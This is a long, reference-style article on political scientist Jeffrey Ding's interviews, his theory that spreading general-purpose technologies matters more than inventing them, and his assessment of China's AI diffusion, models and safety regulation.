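# Jeffrey Ding's talks and interviews on China's AI and the spread of technology

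## Jeffrey Ding and his recorded interviews

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states, above all between the United States and China. He also translates Chinese writing on artificial intelligence for his weekly newsletter, ChinAI, and wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues there that countries rise to economic leadership more by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. Ding has explained and defended that idea, and the research that led to it, in podcasts, book talks and printed interviews since about 2018.

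### From Iowa City to ChinAI

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, when his parents came to the University of Iowa for graduate school. He kept up his Chinese in weekend classes in an apartment basement, as he recalled in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. In several interviews, he uses Iowa as an example of a place that has to be able to use what a famous laboratory invents. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), Sinica podcast host Kaiser Kuo asked him to summarize his book. Ding answered that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on having the best channels between Silicon Valleys and Iowa Cities.

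Ding went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. In 2017, while he was studying there for a master's in international relations, the new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was looking for interns, preferably ones who could read Chinese. Ding applied, got in, and began a report on China's AI development. While working on it, he found a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. Nobody was analyzing it in English, so he translated chapters and emailed them to ten or so friends.

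Those emails became ChinAI. The newsletter had about 8,500 readers when he spoke to McKinsey around 2020. By March 2025 it had more than 12,000, according to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), an episode of the Center for Strategic and International Studies' ChinaPower podcast. Issue 372, Ding's *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026), came out in August. Everyone gets the same content, and readers who can afford to pay cover the cost for the rest.

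Ding completed his doctorate in 2021 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, according to the biography that accompanies GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024). He testified twice to a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China before giving the Senate intelligence committee his testimony *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). That testimony makes the same distinction between innovating and diffusing that recurs in the interviews.

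### Invention, innovation, diffusion

Ding divides technological change into three phases, which he explained most clearly for The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application through a population of users. He says that people who write about technology and international politics tend to stop at innovation, and that they are right to do so for some products. With a new drug, for example, it matters most which firm comes up with it.

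A general-purpose technology is different, because its potential users are the entire economy. Economic historians usually give electricity, the steam engine and the computer as examples. Ding lists three features:

- It has scope for continual improvement.
- It is pervasive, with a wide variety of uses.
- It needs complementary changes. The full benefit arrives only when other technologies, in many sectors, have changed to accommodate it.

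These features make early judgment difficult, as the history of electricity shows. Lighting came first and impressed people, but the largest productivity gains came much later, from electrified factories.

To recognize such a technology before its benefits appear, Ding suggests taking two technologies and asking which changes the other more. AI is forcing the car industry to adapt, while advances in cars do far less to change AI. He made the same comparison with electric vehicles, which have essentially one use, transport, in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the Economic Innovation Group's podcast The New Bazaar. He also cites data on patents and hiring. Machine learning patents draw citations from a much wider range of technology classes than biotechnology patents do, and a broad range of industries advertise for people who know AI.

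This rule of thumb gives clearer answers for some pairs of technologies than for others. It is hard to say, for example, whether AI changes computer chips more than chips change AI. Cardiff Garcia, the host of The New Bazaar, pointed out that biotechnology might make every worker healthier and so raise output everywhere, and Ding agreed. Ding is also careful about AI. He said in *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, that he always calls AI "potentially" the next general-purpose technology.

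The host of that episode, Gus Docker, asked whether innovation and diffusion happen one after the other or run together and feed each other. Ding conceded that they overlap and are hard to separate. In practice, he sorts statistics by which of the two they are closer to. He counts the research budgets of a country's top three companies as innovation and the share of its businesses using cloud computing as diffusion. The concession matters because his assessment of China depends on this sorting.

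### What he thought in 2019

Ding's report for GovAI, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, came out in 2018. He describes it as a descriptive paper by a newcomer to the field with a lot of basic questions about what lay behind China's AI strategy, what the country was doing to advance AI, how well it was doing, and why this mattered. He discussed the answers with Lucas Perry on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in August 2019.

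In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to build a domestic AI industry worth nearly $150 billion and make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. One of the myths that Ding's report tried to dispel was that Beijing ran all this from the top. Ding said that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had already shifted towards AI and that cities such as Shenzhen had set up their own funds, so the central government was joining a movement already under way. A year later, he thought that even his own report had paid too much attention to central policy. If he could rewrite it, he would look harder at local governments and at less-covered firms such as iFlytek, a speech-recognition company.

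Ding had built an "AI Potential Index" to assess how well China was doing. It scored countries on four drivers of AI development: chips, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial ecosystem. The United States scored 33 and China 17, with China behind on everything except data. Ding called the index a first cut and acknowledged that parts of it were crude. The data score was a count of mobile phone users, which has no bearing on who will lead in self-driving cars.

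By the time of the interview he had moved on to a finer breakdown, which gave a more uneven picture. In facial recognition, China published about 900 patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 filed in the United States. In self-driving cars, he thought the American companies Waymo and Cruise were "lapping the field". On one count, the United States also had more than seven times as many military patents for autonomous or unmanned systems. Overall, he ranked China second in the world and did not think it was poised to take the lead.

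Ding also thought Chinese AI would be worth studying even if China turned out to be weak at it, because Americans would use the country as a bogeyman regardless. His example was a leaked National Security Council memo about centralizing the American telecommunications network for 5G. One of its justifications was that China was leading in AI, but it never properly connected AI to 5G.

Perry also asked him about the "AI arms race", a phrase Ding wanted to drop. Arms races involve things that both sides can count. Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, and the Americans and Soviets could count missiles, but AI has no comparable unit. If anything, he said, the competition was over who could better absorb advances from abroad and diffuse them through the economy. Most of the conversation is about patents, talent and government funds, but this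 answer contains the argument of his book, which came out five years later.

Ding has continued to reject the arms-race picture, but his estimate of Chinese laboratories has risen. In 2019 he said that China had nothing on the level of DeepMind or OpenAI. By December 2024 he was telling Garcia that China was getting close to the United States in highly cited papers, patents and the performance of its language models, and might be ahead on some such measures. He still expected the United States to come out in front, but now because of the rest of the economy rather than work at the frontier. Ding had been translating articles about Chinese factory floors for his newsletter since at least 2020, which is a fair reply to a sceptic who finds the new reason convenient.

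### What the translations taught him

ChinAI exists because most of the top Chinese AI developers read English, but few of their American counterparts read Chinese. Ding told The Wire China that his ideas about why China lags in spreading technology came mostly from Chinese-language analysis, and that he doubts he would have reached them from English sources alone.

Ding singles out an article about Shuzhilian, a data-services company in Chengdu, and knife manufacturing. Factories commonly pay people to inspect products for defects. A computer-vision system can do this instead and record the type, location and size of each defect, which speeds up production. According to the article, leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1 percent, while the best foreign producers had rates of 0.2 or 0.3 percent. Ding began calling such uses of AI "unsexy AI". He told McKinsey Global Institute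 that they would never make the front page of *The Wall Street Journal*, but that he thought they were just as important as facial recognition.

Ding drew on translations like this one, and on reports from Alibaba's research institute about how few Chinese businesses had digitized their work, for his 2023 paper on China's "diffusion deficit". He uses the term for a country that is much better at producing advances than at spreading them. He was struck that Chinese writers were often the ones saying China was far behind.

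That candour deserves weight, since these authors had no obvious wish to make their country look bad, but some of them had a commercial interest. Alibaba is a large provider of cloud computing, and a report on how far Chinese firms have to go also gives those firms a reason to buy more of it. The defect rates are best treated as an illustration, because Ding quotes them from memory and his comparison countries changed. He named Germany, South Korea and Switzerland when he spoke to McKinsey, but included Japan in place of South Korea in 2025. ChinAI is also not a systematic survey. Ding told Future of Life Institute that finding the right piece takes about half of his time, and he relies on WeChat accounts, colleagues' group chats and his own taste.

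The translations Ding finds most interesting are about how ordinary people live with AI. One of his favourites is a piece on what Chinese internet users call "artificial challenged intelligence". Some Chinese cities use facial recognition to catch jaywalkers and shame them by showing their faces on a large billboard. One of these systems displayed a face it had picked out from an advertisement on a bus. Foreign reporting tends to present such billboards as evidence of frightening competence, while Chinese people were joking about them. Ding has also translated a survey in which a large majority of Chinese adults opposed sharing their facial data, and an investigation of delivery drivers who ride against the traffic to meet an algorithm's deadlines.

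Ding translated an article by two researchers at a Chinese government think tank who admired what they saw as Washington's unified approach to emerging technologies. They pointed to the many American agencies that kept lists of critical technologies. Ding said that anyone who knew the American side would know the lists were haphazard and did not match. American analysts make the same mistake about Beijing, so each government believes that the other is better organized and moving faster than it really is.

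### The interviews

The questions Ding gets depend a good deal on who is asking. He appeared early on Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk to discuss the 2018 report, and returned for *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (2023), by Schneider and Hauser, where "GPTs" means general-purpose technologies. Lawfare reissued the second conversation when the book came out. Groups that worry about the dangers of AI ask about races and runaway systems. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI 'Race'* (2023), an episode of Your Undivided Attention with Ding and the journalist Karen Hao, covers these subjects. Student journalist Kevin Wang's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) discusses some of the same topics.

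China specialists are more likely to ask what has changed since the book. Kuo asked this, and CISS's *Technology Diffusion and National Strength* (2025), from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, covered recent policy shifts in both countries. The Swiss bank UBS asked questions on behalf of investors. Recordings for a general audience include GZERO Media's *Winning the AI race isn't about who invented it first*, Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) and the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026).

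| Date | Host | Format | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or soon after | ChinaTalk | Podcast | The 2018 report; AI in policing |
| August 2019 | Future of Life Institute | Podcast, **full transcript** | Early index; case against "arms race" |
| About 2020 | McKinsey Global Institute | Podcast, edited transcript | "Unsexy AI"; role of local governments |
| July 2023 | Schneider and Hauser | Podcast, transcript partly for subscribers | How he measured the diffusion deficit |
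| August 2023 | Center for Humane Technology | Podcast | China as an argument against regulating AI |
| After the 2024 book | The Wire China | Printed interview | Definitions; origins of ChinAI |
| November 2024 | GovAI | Book talk, video | Discussion with three AI governance researchers |
| December 2024 | EIG | Podcast, **full transcript** | Signs of a general-purpose technology; replies to critics |
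| March 2025 | Kuo | Podcast, **full transcript** for subscribers | Developments since the book |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Podcast | Advice to Washington on education |
| March 2025 | CISS | Podcast | Military uses; women in science; open source |
| April 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Podcast, **full transcript** (machine-made) | Self-improving AI; how he chooses sources |
| April 2025 | Wang | Printed interview | Huawei's chips; safety cooperation between scientists |
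| 2025 | GZERO Media | Video | Short version for a United Nations forum |
| December 2025 | Good Authority | Podcast | Limits of historical analogy |
| Early 2026 | South China Morning Post | Printed interview | Marathon against sprint; Trump's policies |
| June 2026 | UBS | Printed interview | Signals of adoption; accidents as a brake |

The interviews and their published write-ups contain errors. The Center for Humane Technology attached a correction to its episode because Ding had said that the American chip export controls of October 2022 applied only to military users. They also require a licence to export those chips to any user based in China. The machine-made transcript from April 2025 has "video chips" for Nvidia's chips and "Jeffrey Bing" for Ding, and the Tsinghua page introduces him as Professor Jeffrey Dean. His papers and testimony are safer sources for figures, though the interviews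 are more useful for learning which objections he accepts.

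## Why he thinks spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Ding's argument gets from the factory floor to the balance of power in five steps:

1. Productivity, meaning output per worker or per unit of all inputs combined, keeps an economy growing over decades.
2. Economic strength turns into military and political power.
3. The biggest and longest rises in productivity come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer.
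4. No country can keep a technology like that to itself.
5. The country that adopts it most widely therefore pulls ahead of its rivals.

He used China as an example on ChinaTalk to explain why productivity matters. The country grew for decades on a large, young, low-paid workforce and a move from farms to cities. Both advantages are fading, so further growth has to come from adopting new technologies and getting more out of each worker. He told the Future of Life Institute that if he could pick only one variable to judge a country's long-term power, he would pick productivity.

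Ding calls economic power the most "fungible" kind because a country can convert it into military strength and prestige. His main example is the United States, which had the leading economy before the First World War and then used it for military ends in both world wars. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen questioned this link in a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. They pointed out that countries that are good at spreading technology do not always come to dominate others, and asked whether wars and ambition might cause technology to spread. Ding's historical cases are mostly about which country had the most productive economy, so they do little to settle this.

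### The rival theory

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by dominating the newest fast-growing industry and its exports. He told The Wire China that the theory treats a country almost like a company with a new smartphone. For a short time, the country can sell its product worldwide at monopoly prices. Other countries eventually make their own versions, but by then the first country has reinvested the profits and raised its productivity.

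Leading-sector theorists agree with Ding that productivity leads to growth and growth to power, but they disagree about where the productivity comes from.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Which technology matters | The one behind the newest fast-growing industry | One that most industries can use |
| Source of the advantage | A monopoly on the breakthrough and its exports | Wider adoption at home |
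| When the benefits come | Early, before rivals catch up | Late, once many industries have adapted |
| Who matters most | Leading scientists and inventors | Large numbers of competent engineers |

Ding best illustrates why the benefits come late with the electrified factory. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify replaced only the engine with an electric one, and they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the factory around this. These gains also required power stations, utilities and better turbines. No single inventor or industry could have supplied all of that.

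The same example supports Gus Docker's objection that innovation and diffusion overlap. Working out how to run a factory on separately powered machines was itself an innovation, and the people adopting electricity made it. Ding's distinction holds up better if it separates the original breakthrough from the thousands of adjustments that other people make afterwards. Docker also suggested that a country needs both innovation and diffusion, because the growth from wide adoption pays for the next round of research. Ding accepts that research matters, and wrote in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that better-funded elite laboratories would indirectly help adoption too. But he objects to making more research spending the standard recommendation for every strategic technology.

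On whether a country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself, Ding points to the dynamo, the first industrial electric generator, which inventors in several countries developed at about the same time. He also cites research on developed economies by Andrews and colleagues, which he believes was for the OECD. They found that leading firms abroad now adopt an innovation sooner than they used to, while the rest of each economy takes longer to follow its own leading firms. If they are right, a country now gains less than it used to from being first with a technology, and more from spreading it well at home.

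### Britain and the United States

Britain's rise during the First Industrial Revolution, from roughly 1780 to 1840, is the standard example for leading-sector theory. The familiar account credits James Watt and other great inventors, along with a new cotton industry that came to dominate world markets. Ding draws on economic historians who have revised this account, finding that France also produced many of the major inventions and that Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers.

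Ding says Britain had an advantage because far more of its people understood applied mechanics. Workers attended night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and machinists knew enough to install and maintain iron machinery in many trades. Cheap iron and the machines made from it spread gradually through the economy, and Ding thinks this did more for British productivity than cotton did.

In a review of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Gao (2025) thinks Ding should have said more about artisan networks and informal apprenticeships, which made up for Britain's weak formal education. Ding's point about widespread skill would still hold, but the lesson for governments would change, because funding a college is easier than creating a tradition of apprenticeship.

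Gao also complains that the distinction between general-purpose technologies and leading sectors is sometimes unclear. In the British case, the table of contents of Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), includes iron and steam among the candidates for both categories. A critic could say that this lets Ding count any successful industry as support for his theory. His answer has to be that the two theories predict different things about the same industry. Britain should have gained early and mainly from the iron industry's own profits if iron mattered as a leading sector, but later and mostly in the industries that used iron if it mattered as a general-purpose technology. Ding's thesis compares the theories on timing, the source of the advantage and how widely growth spread.

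The contrast is clearer in the American case, from about 1870 to 1914. The United States became the most productive economy, even though Germany led the world in chemistry and Americans were sending their best chemistry students there for doctorates. Under leading-sector theory, Germany should have overtaken Britain instead.

Ding attributes this to interchangeable parts. Better machine tools let manufacturers cut wood and metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit. The owner of a broken rifle could then replace one piece instead of the whole gun. American firms applied the method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. They used a great deal of machinery, although they did not make the world's most sophisticated machines. By 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones.

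Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained mechanical engineers all over the United States, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for screw threads and other components. Ding finds the same pattern even in chemistry, where Germany made the discoveries but American industry was better prepared to use them widely. American universities had turned chemical engineering into a profession with a common language, and its members could work in oil refining, glass, ceramics or food processing.

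### Japan's stall

Japan is the most useful case for choosing between the theories, because it had what leading-sector theorists look for and still did not overtake the United States. In the 1980s, the American policy establishment feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Ding mentions a poll in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union.

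Japan did come close, reaching about 90 percent of American productivity, counting all inputs, before stalling in the 1990s, Ding told ChinaTalk. On EIG's podcast he put the smallest gap at 5 percent. He says Japan stalled because businesses at home, especially in services, were slow to adopt computers, even as Japanese companies sold electronics to the world. Japan also trained too few software engineers. Its education ministry tried to control the curriculum centrally and built up a few elite departments, while American universities could each design their own courses. The United States also attracted many programmers from abroad, which Japan's immigration rules made difficult.

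Wei and Solingen consider Japan strong evidence for Ding because it dominated a new industry without spreading the technology widely, so the two theories predicted different winners.

It is harder to show that computers explain the stall. Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy were among the causes. His host, Jordan Schneider, had suggested earlier that the effects of such policies even out over ten to forty years, but Japan's long stagnation does not fit that view well. David Kang, another reviewer writing with Drezner and colleagues, blames politics and culture. He calculates that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, and attributes this to an unwillingness to make reforms.

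Kang also argues that Japan was too small to catch up. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, which Ding corrects to about half. Ding replies that he is interested in productivity combined with economic size, and that population alone is a poor guide to power. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose index multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person.

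This answers only part of the objection. On Beckley's index, a country with half of America's population would need about 41 percent more output per person to match it. Wider use of computers would hardly have given Japan so large a lead in output per person. Kang's point about population is therefore a good explanation of why Japan did not overtake the United States in total power, but it does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up. Slow adoption of computers may well be part of the reason, alongside the causes Ding concedes.

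### The Soviet Union

Ding uses the Soviet Union as a warning against judging countries by their research. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and it had huge numbers of scientists. It also put the first satellite into orbit, but the United States built the industries that used satellites.

Ding cites a 1969 report in which the CIA concluded that the Soviet economy lacked the quick, almost biological processes by which new methods spread elsewhere. Planners could order a breakthrough and factories could meet production targets, but smaller enterprises had little incentive of their own to adopt new methods. The Soviet Union never computerized on a large scale, and its productivity stagnated.

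The Soviet case is good evidence that research spending can be a misleading indicator, which is Ding's main point in using it. It is weaker evidence on why some market economies adopt technology faster than others. Central planning damaged the Soviet economy in many ways at once, so it is hard to say how much of the stagnation came from poor diffusion.

### How far the evidence goes

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and a historian who looks for a common factor in three successes and failures will usually find several. In his thesis, Ding discusses selection bias and tests two other explanations: that military threats push states to modernize, and that different kinds of capitalism suit different technologies. He finds more support for his own. Kang complains that the book mentions geography and culture as other possible explanations but does little to examine them.

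The book also has a statistical chapter that, according to Wei and Solingen, tests whether the theory holds beyond the great powers by examining software engineering education and computerization across a larger group of countries. This can help show whether a broad base of skills speeds up adoption. It cannot show that wide adoption makes a country the leading power, because very few countries have ever been in a position to become one.

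Ding also cited research to EIG's Cardiff Garcia in which measures of diffusion predicted long-run productivity growth better than patents and research spending did. One of the better predictors was the number of books published on a technical subject, presumably because people publish manuals for things that others are using. Ding said the result surprised him.

### Ordinary engineers

Ding attributes some countries' faster adoption of a technology to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education, training and industry links that produce many competent engineers in a general-purpose technology. Mechanics' institutes did this for iron machinery, land-grant colleges for interchangeable parts, and computer science departments for computers. He writes in the book that when widespread adoption is the priority, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most".

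His modern example is Yuan Wenkai, who went to an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and runs an automated warehouse for a logistics company that Alibaba controls. Yuan can make existing automation work, though he will not invent a new kind of AI. Ding thinks a country's supply of people like Yuan reveals more than the number of famous researchers it has brought home.

He emphasizes engineers because an engineering discipline turns the tricks of early users into standard procedures that other people can learn. Garcia wondered whether AI might need different skills, such as creativity, and noted that the advice to learn coding had quickly given way to predictions that AI would make coding obsolete. Ding agreed that AI could well need different skills, and said that adopting it might depend largely on communicating well with it. In that case, he would have to look for skill infrastructure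 well beyond engineering schools.

Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and in the White House science office, raised a more basic problem when he co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview. He said that having skilled people is different from being willing to overhaul how a workplace operates, and that the two call for different policies. Ding accepted the distinction. He focuses on skills partly because resistance to change is hard to measure and varies by industry, and partly because he is comparing advanced economies that all have established interests to protect.

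That is a sensible reason for choosing what to study, but it does not show that skills matter more. Ding's own factory example suggests the opposite, since owners got the full benefit of electricity only when they were prepared to rebuild. Kang's account of Japan also describes a country that would not reorganize. Wei and Solingen add that Ding does not say in advance which training institutions will work, so he risks calling a system effective simply because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not specified this. He says the institutions have changed with each revolution and only their function has stayed the same.

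### What he would have Washington do

Ding told ChinaTalk that both times he appeared before the congressional commission on China, his first recommendation was that the status quo was defensible. He thinks the decentralized American system already spreads technology well, and that the government should avoid betting on one version of a technology. Japan made such a bet in the 1980s with its fifth-generation computer project, which concentrated on huge mainframes while the world was turning to personal computers.

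Most of his other proposals are about training and small firms:

- **Community colleges** should get more support to train people who can adapt existing AI models to a particular business.
- **The science part of the CHIPS and Science Act**, a 2022 law best known for subsidizing semiconductor factories, should get its full funding for technical education.
- **Vouchers** could help small companies learn new techniques from leading ones, an idea Ding credits to other scholars.
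- **Links between universities and industry** could include internships that both sides pay for, as in Canada.
- **Advisory services** such as the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which sends specialists to help businesses adopt new technology, deserve more investment.

He would also give smaller universities and businesses better access to computing power, a need he thinks plans for a national research cloud have neglected. The economic case for public money is strongest for training. A company that teaches its staff a widely useful skill may lose them to a competitor, so companies left to themselves will train too few people.

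The politics are more difficult. Ding told Garcia that the semiconductor part of the 2022 act received far more money than the science part, and sooner. Chip manufacturers are a small group with a lot to gain, while better technical education benefits nearly everyone a little and nobody lobbies hard for it. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, calls the book's theory persuasive but "devoid of politics", and doubts that elected leaders will invest in something whose benefits come decades later.

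Ding replied that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and that policymakers had to put the answer into practice. But what happened to the science funding, his own example, is good evidence for Drezner's doubts. More modestly, Ding asks that Washington at least avoid harming itself, for instance by turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

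## His assessment of China's AI

Ding thinks China is much better at producing technical advances than at adopting them, and that American officials rarely look at how well it adopts them. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), one of his two testimonies to the congressional commission on China, he noted that the commission's latest annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

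### How he measured the diffusion deficit

Ding took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators, and sorted the indicators into two groups. The innovation group included the research budgets of a country's top three companies and the quality of its top three universities. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities and the use of information technology. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group.

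| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. Ding published the full argument in a 2024 journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*.

The method is simple, but it tends to show a diffusion deficit in any large middle-income country. "Top three" indicators favour large countries, because a country of 1.4 billion people can easily have three excellent universities and three enormous companies while most of its colleges and firms are mediocre. Measures of how widely people and businesses use computers favour rich countries. The United States drops 15 places, which suggests that part of China's fall comes from the choice of indicators. Averaging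 ranks also treats every indicator as equally important and hides how far apart the countries are.

Ding accepts some of this. He told the Future of Life Institute that the deficit should not be too surprising, because poorer countries generally adopt technology more slowly. He also blames the party-state's control over technology and the small number of places that can train AI engineers. If low income is the main cause, the deficit should shrink as China gets richer, even if its institutions stay the same. Average ranks for a single year are not enough to tell whether income or institutions are the main cause.

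His other evidence is about ordinary business computing, which AI needs because a company that keeps its records on paper has little data for a model to use. He cites an index of access to information technology from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The ranking comes from a 2017 report, and Ding still cited it in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

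Cloud computing shows a similar gap. Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that American firms had an average adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he attributes the lag partly to Chinese censorship and laws about where companies may store data, which make it hard for small businesses to use foreign services such as Dropbox. Large state-owned companies, he adds, worry about the security of handing their data to anyone else. He also cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun to use data-based prediction in their work.

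These figures are old for a country that changes as fast as China. Ding told UBS in June 2026 that China still significantly trails richer economies in cloud computing and digitizing business records, but he gave no newer numbers.

### Counting the places that train engineers

Ding argues that the quality of computer science teaching varies too much for graduate totals to be meaningful. He is responding to some American reports that treat China's larger number of science and engineering graduates as a decisive advantage over the United States. As a minimum standard, he counts universities where at least one researcher has published a paper at a leading AI conference. Using CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, he found 29 such universities in China and 159 in the United States for 2020 and 2021.

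He gave those figures in both of his 2023 testimonies, and Cardiff Garcia read them out on EIG's podcast in December 2024. But on ChinaTalk in July 2023, Ding said the numbers were about 100 and 400. He mentioned the same website and said the measure came from his book manuscript. He did not explain the difference in the testimonies or the interview. He may have counted over more years or been speaking from memory. The American lead is large in both versions, at about four to one in the interview and more than five to one in the testimonies, but the exact numbers are not reliable enough to repeat without this caveat.

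A bigger problem is that publishing at a leading conference is a research achievement, which by Ding's own way of sorting indicators is closer to innovation than to diffusion. The vocational school that trained Yuan Wenkai, Ding's example of an ordinary engineer, would probably not qualify. Most American community colleges, which Ding wants Washington to support, would not qualify either.

He also counts AI papers with at least one author from industry and one from a university, since people who work together pass on what they know. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States produced more than twice as many such papers as China. China's state news agency, Xinhua, has listed the lack of exchange between universities and industry among five weaknesses in the country's supply of AI talent.

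Ding thinks Beijing's spending priorities make this worse. In 2018, China spent a smaller share of its national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research. According to CSIS's summary of his view, China neglects broad technical education in favour of innovation.

China has tried to expand its AI training. The education ministry approved an AI major in 2018, and universities nationwide quickly adopted it. Ding told EIG that an American education department would never impose such a thing, and he prefers letting each university decide whether AI needs its own school or belongs in computer science. He also cites a white paper by the internet company Baidu and a Zhejiang University institute, which found that many Chinese universities lack the computing power and data to give students practical experience. In 2023 he thought it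 was too early to judge the results. Several classes have graduated since then, and a count from 2020 and 2021 misses nearly all of them.

### From "years, not months" to DeepSeek

In June 2023, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao published the essay "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that China was "years, not months" behind its international competitors in large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ding repeated this to the Senate that September. He said Chinese laboratories relied on Western ones to pioneer new approaches, had less high-quality Chinese text to train on, and had to work around political censorship.

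They were also short of chips. Of the Chinese models Ding and Xiao studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, appeared to have had much less computing power than is considered good practice.

This assessment soon became outdated. Ding acknowledged in his essay on the implementation gap that some Chinese models were outscoring their strongest Western rivals on certain benchmarks. He told Garcia that the shortage of Chinese text mattered less now that Chinese labs were also training on English. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones.

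In an April 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ding said the main remaining difference was computing power. The head of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose models had attracted worldwide attention that winter, had named access to advanced chips as one of the company's biggest bottlenecks. Ding thinks the shortage of chips is part of the reason Chinese companies concentrated on smaller, more efficient models. DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Another company, ModelBest, tries to fit more ability into fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Many Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download and adapt, and by late summer 2024 Alibaba's open model was beating Meta's on many benchmarks.

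All this is consistent with Ding's theory, since he expects several countries to share the frontier of a general-purpose technology. But in 2023 he told the Senate that America's lead in AI capabilities "should endure". One of his reasons, the weakness of Chinese models, is now much less convincing.

The small open models might help China with adoption too. Ding's essay drew on a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone about why companies were not using large models. General models did badly at specific industrial tasks, adapting them took expensive labour and computing, and buyers could not easily compare them. Smaller models that are free to download reduce the expense but do little about the other two problems. Kuo asked Ding whether open source and China's big technology companies might finally be closing the deficit.

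But American companies can download the same models. Ding gives the example of Perplexity, an American search company that offers DeepSeek's R1 among other models. If he is right about skills, free models should help most in whichever country has the most people able to adapt them.

By June 2026 Ding was putting more weight on demand. He told UBS that Chinese laboratories were investing far less in computing than American ones because they had less money and restricted access to chips and, perhaps most importantly, because Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for language models. On this account, slow adoption at home also holds back research, which is similar to Gus Docker's earlier argument that a country needs both research and adoption.

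But companies that won't pay for AI may still use it. A factory can run a free Chinese model on its own computers without buying a subscription, so China's success with open models makes subscription revenue a poor measure of how much its companies use AI.

### Safety and "anquan"

Ding thinks Chinese and American AI safety practices are more similar than many people expect, although he told the Future of Life Institute that the subject needs a lot more research. He cited Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found many parallels between Chinese companies' safety commitments and those made by companies at international AI summits. Ding has read Chinese companies' papers on safety and security, and says the companies often look at what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do and try to adapt it.

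Chinese regulators also borrow ideas from abroad. A draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has provisions much like those in the European Union's AI Act. China also requires providers of generative AI to carry out a security assessment and disclose information about their training data for a public registry. By some accounts, officials took the idea for the registry from New York.

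Translated terms can be misleading, though. English-speaking safety researchers use "value alignment" to mean getting a powerful AI system to do what its designers intend, while Chinese writers sometimes use the equivalent term to mean making sure a chatbot avoids politically sensitive content. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers preventing accidents as well as preventing theft or misuse, which many English-speaking specialists try to keep separate.

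A Chinese company that promises *anquan* (safety or security) and value alignment may be promising to prevent accidents, to stop hackers or to censor its model. Counting commitments doesn't show which of these a company means, so the evidence of convergence is weaker. It would be more informative to know what companies test for and what they do when a model fails.

In April 2023, Beijing issued draft censorship rules that required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is close to impossible for a model trained on vast amounts of internet text. Beijing later relaxed some of the rules, but Ding still expects its general approach to censorship to slow the spread of generative AI.

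### The argument that China is ahead

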